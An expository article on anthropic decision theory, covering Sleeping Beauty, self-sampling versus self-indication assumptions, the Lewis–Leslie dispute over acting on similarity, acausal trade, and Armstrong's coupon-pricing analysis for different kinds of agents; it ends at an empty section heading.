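# Anthropic decision theory, acausal trade and updateless decision theory

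## Not knowing which observer one is, and dealing with others out of reach

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a rule for making choices when an agent does not know which of several possible observers it is. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong first set it out in 2011 and revised it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the fact of one's own existence, not to the AI company Anthropic. The same way of thinking bears on acausal trade, in which agents who can never meet or communicate each do something for the other's benefit.

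Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about where in the world one is, rather than about what the world is like, and it can remain however much one knows about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells two standard examples. In John Perry's, an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know who he is or which aisle he is standing in. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

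Armstrong poses a milder, everyday version of the problem. Anyone alive can be certain of having had parents, but what probability should a person who knows nothing else assign to having siblings?

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most of the literature works on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is, then put her back to sleep at the end of the day. If the coin fell heads, they do not wake her again. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. Beauty knows the procedure in advance. When she wakes up, how probable should she think it is that the coin fell heads?

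One variant has no sleeper. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, described an "incubator", a mindless machine in an otherwise empty world that tosses a coin and then creates people. In the version Armstrong uses, heads produces one person in one room and tails produces two identical people in two identical rooms. (Bostrom had heads and tails reversed, and gave the two men beards of different colours that they could not see in the dark.) The problem is what someone who finds herself in a room, and knows how the machine works, should think about the coin.

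The two cases have the same structure, except for one difference that matters later. Beauty existed before the coin toss, but nobody in the incubator did. On Sunday, Beauty had an opinion about the coin and could have made plans for her later selves.

### Two ways of counting oneself

There are two well-known answers, and each rests on an assumption about what sort of random draw one should take oneself to be.

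Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should keep the non-anthropic probability of each world, which is the probability an outsider would give it without using the fact that he exists. Within each world, she should then reason as if she were a random draw from the observers who actually exist there and belong to her "reference class", taken for now to be all the awakened Beauties. The coin is fair, so heads and tails get 1/2 each. If it fell heads, today is certainly Monday. If it fell tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. The probability of Monday is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and that of Tuesday is 1/4. People who give this answer are called halfers. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so waking up gives her no reason to change her mind about the coin.

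Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should instead reason as if she were randomly drawn from all the observers she might be, across all the worlds her evidence allows. These are Beauty on Monday after heads, Beauty on Monday after tails, and Beauty on Tuesday after tails. The coin gives each awakening the same 1/2 chance of occurring, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The probability of heads is then 1/3, which is the thirder position, and the probability of Monday is 2/3. Armstrong motivates the rule by imagining many parallel universes, half with heads and half with tails. Two thirds of all the awakenings happen in tails universes, and Beauty cannot tell hers apart from any of the others.

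| Probability, on waking, of | SSA (halfer) | SIA (thirder) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row follows from the others by the ordinary rule for conditional probability: (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3 for SSA and (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2 for SIA. The SSA result is a problem for halfers. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening, and a halfer who learns the day would then have to give 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that has not been tossed. Thirders have to explain why Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday thinking that the probability of heads is 1/2 and wakes up exactly as she expected to, now thinks it is 1/3. Armstrong observes that people tend to want 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday, but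 the standard rule for updating does not allow both. Philosophers have tried giving up each of the two intuitions, and some have tried giving up the rule.

Giving up the rule is less drastic than it sounds, because it already fails for beliefs about the time. The usual rule for revising beliefs on evidence is conditionalization, under which a person who becomes certain of something stays certain of it for good. That works for the atomic number of lead, but a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon could never come to believe by conditionalization alone that noon has arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that the rule needs some amendment for self-locating beliefs, but it lists many incompatible amendments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that Beauty's answer depends on whether there are genuine norms that tie a person's beliefs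 at one time to her beliefs at another. If there are, a half is the most plausible answer; if there are not, the answer is a third.

Bostrom used the name SIA only for the advice to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. It now usually refers to that advice combined with SSA, a combination that Bostrom described but rejected.

### Who belongs in the reference class

Bostrom's simplest argument for accepting something like SSA uses a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet that way, ninety of them win. SIA gives the same answer because the number of prisoners is known. The two assumptions give different answers only when the hypotheses differ over how many observers there are, which is also when SSA's reference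 class begins to matter.

Suppose the woman in the incubator learns that she is in Room 1, which the machine fills however the coin lands. If tails would have put a second person in Room 2, she could have found herself there. The fact that she did not is some evidence for heads, and under SSA the probability of heads rises to 2/3. If tails would instead have put a rock in Room 2, she could never have found herself being the rock, so she has learned nothing about the coin and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Her answer depends on what would have been in Room 2, even though she knows she is not there. Bostrom lists cases between a person and a rock, including a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, a superintelligent computer, and a person who cannot follow the reasoning, but at that stage of the book he leaves open where to draw the line.

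The choice of reference class can change SSA's answer considerably. Suppose Beauty's class also includes N bystanders who exist however the coin lands. If it lands heads, one of the N + 1 members of the class is an awakened Beauty; if it lands tails, two of the N + 2 members are. Once Beauty takes into account that she is in the experiment, SSA gives heads a probability of (N + 2)/(3N + 4). This is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.35 with ten, and almost exactly 1/3 with billions, so a halfer who uses a large enough reference class gives nearly the same answer as a thirder. SIA's answer does not depend on the reference class, provided the class includes every observer she might be, and this is one of SIA's main attractions.

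### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Even if Beauty knew what to believe about the coin, she still wouldn't know what to do, because if it fell tails there are two instances of her, and both will make the same decision. Decision theorists had been arguing for decades, in a different setting, about whether this kind of link gives someone a reason to act differently.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes two people in separate rooms. Each can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other leaves the thousand.

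| | The other leaves it | The other takes it |
|---|---|---|
| **One leaves the thousand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **One takes the thousand** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The sums are what the person choosing the row receives. Both people would rather get a million dollars each than a thousand each. But whatever the other does, each gets exactly a thousand dollars more by taking the money.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing done in one room affects the other, so the probability q that the other person leaves the money is the same for both acts. Leaving the money is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking it is worth $1,000 more, so the causal theorist takes it for every value of q.

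Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The result here depends on how closely the two people resemble each other. Let p be the probability that they decide alike. Leaving the money is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking it is worth $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p), so leaving it is better whenever p is above 0.5005. Lewis gives the same figure and points out that it is not demanding. Two strangers with broadly similar habits of mind might reach it. For exact copies, p is 1, and the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

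Lewis would still take the thousand, no matter how alike the two people are. He granted that those who leave the money will probably come out richer, but argued that each of them would have been a thousand dollars richer still if he had taken it, since his choice did not affect whether the million came. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the difference between auspiciousness and efficacy. Leaving the money is a good sign about the other person, but it does nothing to bring about the good outcome. A causal theorist can agree that it would be wise to train oneself beforehand to be someone who leaves the money, and still hold that leaving it is a mistake when the moment comes.

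Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thought this was badly wrong. He imagined walking up to what looks like a huge mirror, putting out a hand and touching flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure opposite is his exact double. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills a second bird on the other side. Leslie does not cause the second death, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone, a relation he called "quasi-causation". The argument that one does better by taking the money whatever the other does assumes that the two choices could vary separately, which is impossible for exact doubles in this universe. He also thought that the copy does not have to be perfect. With the same payoffs in minutes of freedom instead of dollars, and a computer model that matches his choice 92% of the time, the evidential calculation gives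 920,000 expected minutes for holding out and 81,000 for confessing.

Leslie and Lewis disagreed about whether a person may act on a connection that runs through similarity, without causal influence. Neither disputed the other's arithmetic. Nearly everything written about acausal trade is based on Leslie's view, so a reader who sides firmly with Lewis will accept little of it.

### Trade without contact

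Ada and Bruno are agents in separate universes. Ada wants there to be statues and does not mind which universe they are in. Bruno feels the same way about gardens. Ada's universe has deep soil and very little stone, while Bruno's is nearly all stone. With a year's work, Ada can make one statue or three gardens, and Bruno can make one garden or three statues. If each makes what they themselves value, there will be one statue and one garden, but if each makes what the other values, there will be three of each. They cannot communicate, and neither will ever find out what the other did.

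If they make things for each other, each because of how it expects the other to reason, they are engaging in acausal trade. The Alignment Forum post *Acausal Trade* defines this as two agents reaching a deal although they cannot interact causally, sometimes without being sure that the other exists. The post's example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, "either in the next room or the next universe", and it distinguishes the two cases. One will meet the copy in the next room after the decision, but not the copy in the next universe.

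Ada also faces a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Bruno makes, she gets one more statue by making her own. If she makes gardens and he makes a garden too, she has no statues and he has four gardens. Under CDT, she should make statues. Under EDT, her choice depends on p, the probability that Bruno decides as she does. Trading is worth 3p statues and refusing is worth p + 4(1 − p), so she should trade if p is above 2/3. This threshold is higher than in Lewis's case because there is less to gain. It is also harder to meet because Bruno is not a copy of Ada. He has different goals and lives elsewhere, and she has to work out what he wants without asking him.

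Agents like Bruno may really exist. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, starts from the view that the universe is probably vast or infinite and holds enormous numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another. With so many civilisations, some agents are likely to resemble humans closely enough that a human's decision is evidence about theirs. Treutlein calls cooperation on this basis "evidential cooperation in large worlds" and reserves "acausal trade" for agents who reach agreement by simulating each other. The wider sense of "acausal trade", which covers both, is more convenient.

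Diminishing returns are enough to produce these gains, even when the universes are less lopsided than Ada's and Bruno's. In one of Treutlein's toy models, the value an agent produces for a goal grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If two agents have 100 units each and spend everything on their own goals, each gets √100 = 10. If both split their resources evenly between the two goals, each gets √50 from its own universe and √50 from the other, or about 14.1. If only one splits, it gets 7.1 and the other gets 17.1. The agents cannot exchange messages and nobody can enforce a bargain, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma, though Treutlein's version has a very large number of players.

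### Where the two puzzles meet

An agent dealing with counterparts it cannot see or affect may not know how many there are, which of them it is, or whether they decide as it does. It may also be unable to secure their side of a deal before carrying out its own, as a merchant can by taking the money before she hands over the goods.

The woman in the incubator is already in this position. If the coin fell tails she has a counterpart, and if it fell heads she is alone. The chance that there is someone in another room is 2/3 by SIA and 1/2 by SSA, so the dispute about the coin is also a dispute about how likely she is to have anyone to cooperate with. Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. The first gives tails a probability of only 1/2 but counts the results of both copies' choices there,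 while the second gives tails 2/3 but counts only the results of her own choice. Their choices therefore generally don't reveal which probability they assign to tails.

There are three competing views of what an agent in this position should do. On Armstrong's view, ADT, the agent should assign no probability to being any particular observer. It should maximise expected utility using the outsider's probabilities of the worlds, taking into account how its decision is linked to the decisions of others. On the updateless view, which goes with updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should choose the policy for acting on observations that looks best by the prior, before it has learned anything about its own situation, and then carry out the part that applies to what it sees. Armstrong regards ADT as the anthropic case of UDT. On the updating view, the agent should update its probabilities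 on finding itself where it is, and act on the result.

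## Armstrong's view: find the decision without the probability

Armstrong goes through the usual accounts of what a probability measures and finds that they fit either a half or a third as Beauty's probability for heads, depending on a choice that never comes up in ordinary life.

The simplest account of probability is long-run frequency. Suppose the researchers run the experiment a thousand times and the coin lands heads in half of the runs. That makes 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. If Beauty says "tails" every time she wakes, she is right at two thirds of the awakenings but in only half of the runs. She is a thirder if she counts awakenings and a halfer if she counts runs, and this account gives no reason to prefer either count.

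Treating probability as a degree of belief has the same problem. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but for Beauty "half the time" could mean half of her estimates or half of the experiments. Her answer also depends on the order in which she reasons. She gets 1/2 if she weighs the worlds first and 1/3 if she weighs the awakenings first. Armstrong doesn't trust intuition to settle the question either. Evolution gave people a strong sense of which future person will be them, which keeps them from ignoring danger in the belief that someone else will be hurt, but none of their ancestors had to cope with being duplicated.

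There are also formal arguments that a rational agent must have probabilities. One uses Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Another is Cox's theorem, that any consistent way of grading uncertainty has to work like probability. Both constrain how an agent updates, but she can still start from different priors, so neither settles the choice between SIA and SSA. Some philosophers have built Dutch books that favour the thirder. Armstrong replies that these rely on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty cares about money that her other copies win or lose.

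### The same bet from different beliefs

One might hope to discover Beauty's probability by watching her bet, but that requires knowing her decision theory. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, works through a bet that wins $60 if the coin fell heads and loses $40 if it fell tails, and that Beauty can take each time she wakes. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that after tails she will take it twice, so its value is 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $80 = −$10, and she refuses. A halfer who follows CDT counts only the bet in front of her. That is worth 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40 = $10, and she accepts. (Schwarz thinks Beauty shouldn't be following EDT in the first place.)

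People who assign different probabilities can also make the same choices. A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT, for example, generally choose alike. In Armstrong's main example, Beauty can buy a coupon for £x every time she wakes, and each coupon pays £1 if the coin fell tails. A thirder who follows CDT expects to gain 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x from the coupon, which is positive for any price below £2/3. A halfer who follows EDT counts both purchases after tails and expects to gain 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, which is also positive below £2/3.

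How much responsibility Beauty takes for a joint decision also matters. If ten people must vote unanimously to pass a policy, each could credit her own vote with all of the policy or with a tenth of it. A thirder who follows EDT but claims only half the credit for what two copies do together will also pay up to £2/3.

This is weaker evidence against anthropic probabilities than it may seem. People's choices can fail to reveal their beliefs in ordinary life too, since a man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely or may just hate getting wet. And Beauty's probability that today is Monday has a use apart from betting, because she could turn on a radio and find out. Armstrong also needs to show that the arguments that normally force an agent to have one particular set of probabilities fail here. He seems to be right that they don't settle whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/3. But that doesn't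 mean the two answers are equally good, and he later changed his mind about whether they are.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs approached the problem through decisions before Armstrong did. Briggs argued in 2010 that the right probability depends on the right decision theory, and that causal decision theorists should be thirders. But Briggs was using decisions to find the probability, while Armstrong looks for the right decision without settling the probability at all.

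### What copies can disagree about

An ADT agent uses only what halfers and thirders already agree on: the outsider's probabilities of the worlds, her own utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and ordinary decision theory for cases where nobody is unsure who she is.

Beauty's utility function has to include how she feels about her copies, and Sleeping Beauty problems usually leave this out. Identical agents can want different things. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". They describe their preferences in the same words, but each favors a different country. Similarly, two copies who both think "everything for me" each want everything for a different person. It isn't obvious that Beauty on Monday would give up a chocolate so that Beauty on Tuesday could have three, and it is even less obvious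 that a stranger would do this for another stranger when a machine has just created them in separate rooms.

In *Anthropic decision theory I*, Armstrong (2011) sorted agents into four types. A non-indexical agent, which he first called "selfless", cares about a cause, such as saving the rainforests, and not about anyone's welfare, including her own. Indexical words, such as "I" and "here", refer to different things depending on who uses them, and this agent's goals contain none. A total utilitarian wants to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, while an average utilitarian wants to maximise the average. A selfish agent cares only about herself. Armstrong had to split this last type in two, and had done so by 2017.

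### Three principles

Armstrong uses three principles in place of the missing probability, and he lists them from the most intuitive to the least.

Anthropic diachronic consistency is the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. An agent whose preferences shift predictably can lose money to anyone who sells her something now and buys it back for less later, so she has a reason to bind herself. She can put money in escrow, make a public promise, have herself tied to the mast like Ulysses, or rewrite her own code if she has access to it. Beauty on Sunday can bind both of her later selves, but Beauty on Monday cannot bind Beauty on Tuesday, because the amnesia drug will erase her memory of the commitment.

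Under Armstrong's principle of irrelevant outside details, identical agents decide alike in two anthropic problems if they face identical choices with identical consequences and probabilities. How the problems came about makes no difference. To motivate this, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty another drug, which erases her memory of everything before Monday but leaves her preferences and knowledge intact. When she wakes, someone offers to restore the lost memories for a fee, for just long enough to help her decide about the coupon. It seems that she shouldn't pay, since nothing she could learn from them would change her decision. Her earlier self would certainly not want her to spend money on them.

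Under the principle of irrelevant inside details, agents should decide alike in two situations if the setup, the possible linked decisions and each agent's utility under every linked decision are the same in both, and all the agents know this. A linking restricts which joint decisions two agents can reach. For example, identical copies cannot decide that one will buy the coupon and the other will refuse it at the same price. Each could toss a coin to decide, but both would have the same probability of buying.

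### The price of the coupon

Beauty's utility is proportional to money. If she is non-indexical, she can give any winnings to her cause, where each pound does the same amount of good.

On Sunday, a non-indexical Beauty knows that her later selves will all follow the same rule. Suppose they buy at £x. After heads there is one purchase, and the cause loses x. After tails there are two, and the cause gains 2(1 − x). The expected gain is

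1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. At 60p, for example, the cause gains 80p after tails and loses 60p after heads, so buying is worth 10p on average. At 70p it gains 60p or loses 70p, and buying is a mistake. Beauty therefore wants her later selves to pay up to £2/3, and by the consistency principle she can see to it that they do. That is the price one would expect from a thirder, but the only probability in the calculation is the 1/2 of a fair coin.

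CDT poses no difficulty on Sunday, because whatever Beauty resolves then will cause both later purchases. A problem could arise only after she wakes. If she is non-indexical, has made no resolution, assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and counts only the effects of the current purchase, she will pay no more than £1/2. Her Sunday self would regret that at any price between £1/2 and £2/3, so the consistency principle requires her to buy at those prices too.

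In the incubator case there was no Sunday and nobody to make a resolution, so Armstrong uses the second principle. If the machine had started with one woman and copied her or not depending on the coin, the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities would all be the same. The woman in the incubator should therefore also pay up to £2/3.

A total utilitarian arrives at the same price for a slightly different reason. She values the money because it makes whoever wins it better off, and after tails there are two winners. She should also care about the seller of the coupon, so the seller has to be a machine without feelings, and the money has to be created or destroyed when the bet is settled. She need not be selfless, either. She may want a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, as long as she doesn't mind which Sleeping Beauty gets it.

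The result changes for an average utilitarian who cares only about the copies. After heads, the average gain is −x. After tails, each copy gains 1 − x, so the average is also 1 − x, however many copies there are. Buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x on average, so she should pay at most £1/2, as a halfer would. At 60p she expects to lose 10p, while the other two expect to gain 10p.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, describes a case where it makes sense for Beauty to care about the average over her own Monday and Tuesday, odd as that sounds. She takes her winnings and losses in chocolate, eaten on the spot, and values only remembering the pleasure a week later. If the coin lands tails, the drug means she will remember only one of the two days, so a second helping adds nothing.

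Few average utilitarians would leave everyone else out of the average. Suppose this one also cares about Ω other people, who exist whichever way the coin lands. Buying then raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails and lowers it by x/(1 + Ω) after heads. These are equal at

x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω),

which is £1/2 when Ω is zero, about 65p when it is ten, and just under £2/3 when it is very large. The formula is the same as the one for SSA's probability of tails when the reference class contains Ω bystanders. Armstrong points out the parallel. Under SSA it is puzzling that Beauty's belief about a coin should depend on whom she classes as an observer. It is much less puzzling that an average utilitarian's decision should depend on whom she includes in the average, though people who dislike average utilitarianism have always complained about exactly that.

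### Two ways of being selfish

Selfish copies have different preferences from one another, so the consistency principle does not apply to them and Armstrong has to rely on the third principle. He also has to say what a selfish agent wants in a world where she might not have existed.

To keep track of this, he names the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They differ only in name. If the coin fell tails, both exist. If it fell heads, only one does, and it is equally likely to be either. This makes three possible worlds, with non-anthropic probabilities of 1/4 (only Sleeping Beauty exists), 1/4 (only Snow White exists) and 1/2 (both exist). The table gives the utility of each world by Sleeping Beauty's values if whoever exists buys the coupon at £x. Snow White's utilities are the same with the two heads worlds swapped.

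| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The two kinds of selfishness differ in the second row. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about one particular woman, so she places no value on a world containing only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty ignores Snow White when both of them exist, but counts Snow White as herself when only Snow White exists, because the two are psychologically identical. People divide in the same way over a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Some would happily use it, while others would regard using it as suicide.

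For the psychologically selfish agent, buying is worth

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

so she pays up to £1/2. Her column is the same as the average utilitarian's in every world, and by the third principle the two must decide alike. For the physically selfish agent, it is worth

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

so she pays up to £2/3. This is exactly half of the total utilitarian's 1 − 3x/2. Halving all of an agent's utilities makes no difference to what she should choose, so Armstrong again applies the third principle and matches her with the total utilitarian.

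The factor of two does matter for agents with mixed motives. If Beauty gives equal weight to total utilitarian and psychologically selfish values, the gain from buying is proportional to (1 − 3x/2) + (1/2 − x), so she will pay up to 60p. If she mixes the two kinds of selfishness equally, she will pay up to about 57p.

| Type of agent | Expected gain at price £x | Pays up to | What the result rests on |
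|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 | Consistency, plus outside details in the incubator |
| Total utilitarian | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 | The same |
| Average utilitarian among copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 | The same |
| Psychologically selfish | 1/2 − x | £1/2 | Inside details, by comparison with the average utilitarian |
| Physically selfish | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 | Inside details, by comparison with the total utilitarian |

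### Trouble with selfish agents

The 2011 version had only one kind of selfish agent, who paid up to £1/2. Armstrong argued that this agent faced the same worlds, linked decisions and payoffs as the average utilitarian, and that decision theory depends only on these. Readers criticized this argument almost immediately.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, asked what a selfish woman in the incubator should do if she learns that she is in Room 1 and can then buy a ticket, priced at x dollars, that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong found that she would change her mind. Before she knows her room, she plans what to do if she is in Room 1. After heads she gains 1 − x. After tails she has only a half chance of being the woman in Room 1, so the ticket costs her x/2 on average. She therefore plans to pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, the ticket costs her all of x after tails, so she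 will pay only up to 1/2. If the price is 60 cents, she plans to buy the ticket but refuses once she learns her room. Armstrong accepted this. He explained that learning her room changes her utility as well as her information, and that someone could take advantage of her if she doesn't stick to her plan.

Wei Dai's second case involves no copying. Researchers take a hundred people off the street and toss a coin. They tell 99 of them truthfully how it landed and tell the remaining one the opposite. By common sense, a selfish person who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose selfishness means averaging over the people one might be, and those are the people who heard "heads". The average gain from buying the ticket at price x is then 1 − x in the heads world and −x in the tails world, so the limit is 50 cents. Such a person would rarely learn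 anything from evidence. Armstrong answered that averaging over all hundred gives 99 cents, and that an average over only those who heard "heads" has to allow for how much more often people hear it when it is true. That seems right, but a selfish agent then has to decide whom to average over, which is the reference class problem again.

Three years later, *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), by the pseudonymous Beluga, argued that the selfish price should be £2/3 (the original uses dollars). Beluga thought it made no sense to ask what someone should have committed to before a coin toss that determined whether she would exist. Beluga instead imagined that each of the two cells already contains a gnome before the toss. If a human appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome takes on her goals and advises her. A human is twice as likely to appear in any given cell after tails as after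 heads, so a gnome who sees one should put the probability of tails at 2/3. This is ordinary updating, not anthropic reasoning. The gnome therefore advises the selfish human to pay up to £2/3, and Beluga saw no reason for her to ignore that advice.

If the gnome used its 2/3 probability and also counted both winners on behalf of a total utilitarian, it would count the copies twice and recommend paying £4/5. Another contributor, lackofcheese, traced the difference between the utilitarian and selfish cases to the gnome whose cell stays empty. A utilitarian cares about what happens in that case because a human in the other cell is losing money, but a selfish human does not exist there and so has no stake in it. For her, the gnome's four equally likely cases give 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), which is the physically selfish column of the table.

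Armstrong tried having a gnome with an empty cell adopt the goals of the nearest human instead. This gnome loses x in the case where it previously had nothing at stake, so the price drops back to £1/2. lackofcheese objected that the gnome cares about a world that its human does not care about. Beluga then played devil's advocate for the halfer, asking why a selfish woman should identify with whoever would have been in her cell if the coin had landed the other way, since they would have the cell in common but no shared past. Beluga wondered whether there might be two coherent kinds of egoist, one who bets like a thirder and one who bets like a halfer. The 2017 paper takes much the same position.

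lackofcheese had one more complaint about the halfer. Suppose a lone human is equally likely to be in either cell. A selfish woman who averages over the people she might be will pay £1/2 for the tails coupon, but if she learns which cell she is in, she will pay £2/3. Which cell it is has no bearing on the payoff, and she would raise her price whichever one it turned out to be. The psychologically selfish agent of 2017 can avoid this. If she goes on treating her decision as linked to that of the woman who might have been in the other cell, and counts that woman as herself when she is alone, her price stays at £1/2.

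So both kinds of selfish agent can be consistent, but only once they have decided what they want in a world where someone else exists in their place. Few people have any view about that, and anyone who asks what she should pay for her own sake will probably feel that ADT leaves her to answer the question herself. Armstrong thinks the problem is the idea of selfishness. He argues that people should work out their identity from what they care about, rather than the other way round, and that selfish agents would want to redefine their selfishness if they could.

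### What the third principle assumes

The principle of irrelevant inside details covers only the outcomes that linked agents can actually reach, which for copies excludes "I buy and she doesn't." A causal decision theorist may suspect that this assumes EDT without saying so, since Lewis's case for taking the thousand dollars involved holding the other person's choice fixed while varying one's own. Armstrong expects this objection and replies that any agent, even a causal one, would want others and her own future copies to behave this way, and that selfish agents could treat the principle as a deal that benefits all of them if everyone keeps it.

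Lewis could have agreed with all of that and still taken the money. The dispute over CDT matters little in the coupon problem, at least. A selfish Beauty doesn't care what the other woman pays, so the link between their decisions doesn't affect her payoff when both exist. It would matter more in a prisoner's dilemma between selfish copies, where each copy's payoff depends on what the other does.

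Manfred, a commenter on the 2011 posts, found a different gap. The first version of the principle required only that two problems have the same linked decisions and the same utilities. Suppose an average utilitarian faces a second coin toss, so that heads-heads creates one person, heads-tails creates nobody, and each of the two tails results creates one person. There are still three possible people, one who loses x and two who gain 1 − x, but they now live in three separate worlds, and the average utilitarian's price rises from £1/2 to £2/3. Armstrong responded by also requiring the "same setup", meaning the same worlds with the same number of people in each.

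Manfred objected that two agents can agree about the worlds, the probabilities and the utilities and still combine them differently. One weights the heads and tails worlds equally and gets (1 − 2x)/2. The other weights each world by how often she would find herself in it and gets (2 − 3x)/2, which gives the thirder's price. The principle rules out the second agent only if we have already decided to weight worlds by the outsider's probabilities.

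This objection is fair, particularly against ADT's treatment of selfish agents. The non-indexical agent and the utilitarians can consider the whole experiment from Sunday, when everyone agrees that heads has a probability of 1/2. A selfish woman in the incubator cannot do this because she did not exist on Sunday. Someone who thinks that finding oneself in a room is evidence about the coin will say that she should use that evidence, and the three principles do not show that this is a mistake.

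### Different questions

By 2019, Armstrong had given up part of his original position, the claim that anthropic probabilities don't exist. He wrote in *Anthropic probabilities* that there are several, each the correct answer to a different question.

Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A powerful AI tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a tunnel if the coin lands heads, or 99 if it lands tails. You wake up in the tunnel. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

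One thing this could mean is: of all the people who might be in the tunnel, across all the possible worlds, what proportion are in a heads world? For every possible person created by heads there are 99 created by tails, so the answer is 1%, which is SIA's. Restricting the question to people with exactly your experiences makes no difference. Alternatively, one could work out what fraction of each world's observers are in a heads tunnel, average this over the worlds, and divide by the average fraction who are in any tunnel. If N other observers exist outside the tunnel, this gives

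(N + 99)/(100N + 198),

which is SSA's answer. It is 1/2 when N is zero and close to 1% when N is large.

Taking these averages only over people with exactly your experiences gives a third theory, full non-indexical conditioning, in which you condition on everything you have observed, however trivial. While all 99 copies are having the same experiences, the theory gives a probability of a half. As their experiences diverge through details such as a noise or an itch, the probability moves towards 1%, even though these details have nothing to do with the coin. Armstrong considers this a serious defect.

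In ordinary situations these questions all have the same answer, so people never had to notice that they were different. If the radio announces that there are 99 cars in the right lane of a dark tunnel and one in the left, the chance of being in the left lane is 1% whichever question is asked. Armstrong suggests telling which question a person has in mind by asking what she wants when she says "the coin fell tails". Wanting most of her copies to be right goes with SIA and corresponds to the total utilitarians who bought coupons. Wanting her copies to be right in most universes goes with SSA and corresponds to the average utilitarians, who bought them at a different price.

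ADT now answers the separate question of which act is best, given what the agent knows about the observers, how their decisions are linked and what she wants. She can answer it without settling any of the other questions, so the coupon prices still hold after Armstrong's change of mind. The restatement is less useful to someone in the tunnel who has no bet to place and no stake in whether her copies are right, and who just wants to know how surprised to be if she turns on the light and finds herself alone. She can pick any of the proportions, because each correctly answers a different question.

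## Bets on how many counterparts exist

Halfers and thirders disagree about the value of Sleeping Beauty's coupon by less than 17p, because her possible worlds differ by only one awakening. The disagreement becomes enormous when one possible world holds vastly more people than another. Armstrong demonstrates ADT on two well-known problems of this kind, one where SIA gives an awkward result and one where SSA does.

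### The Presumptuous Philosopher

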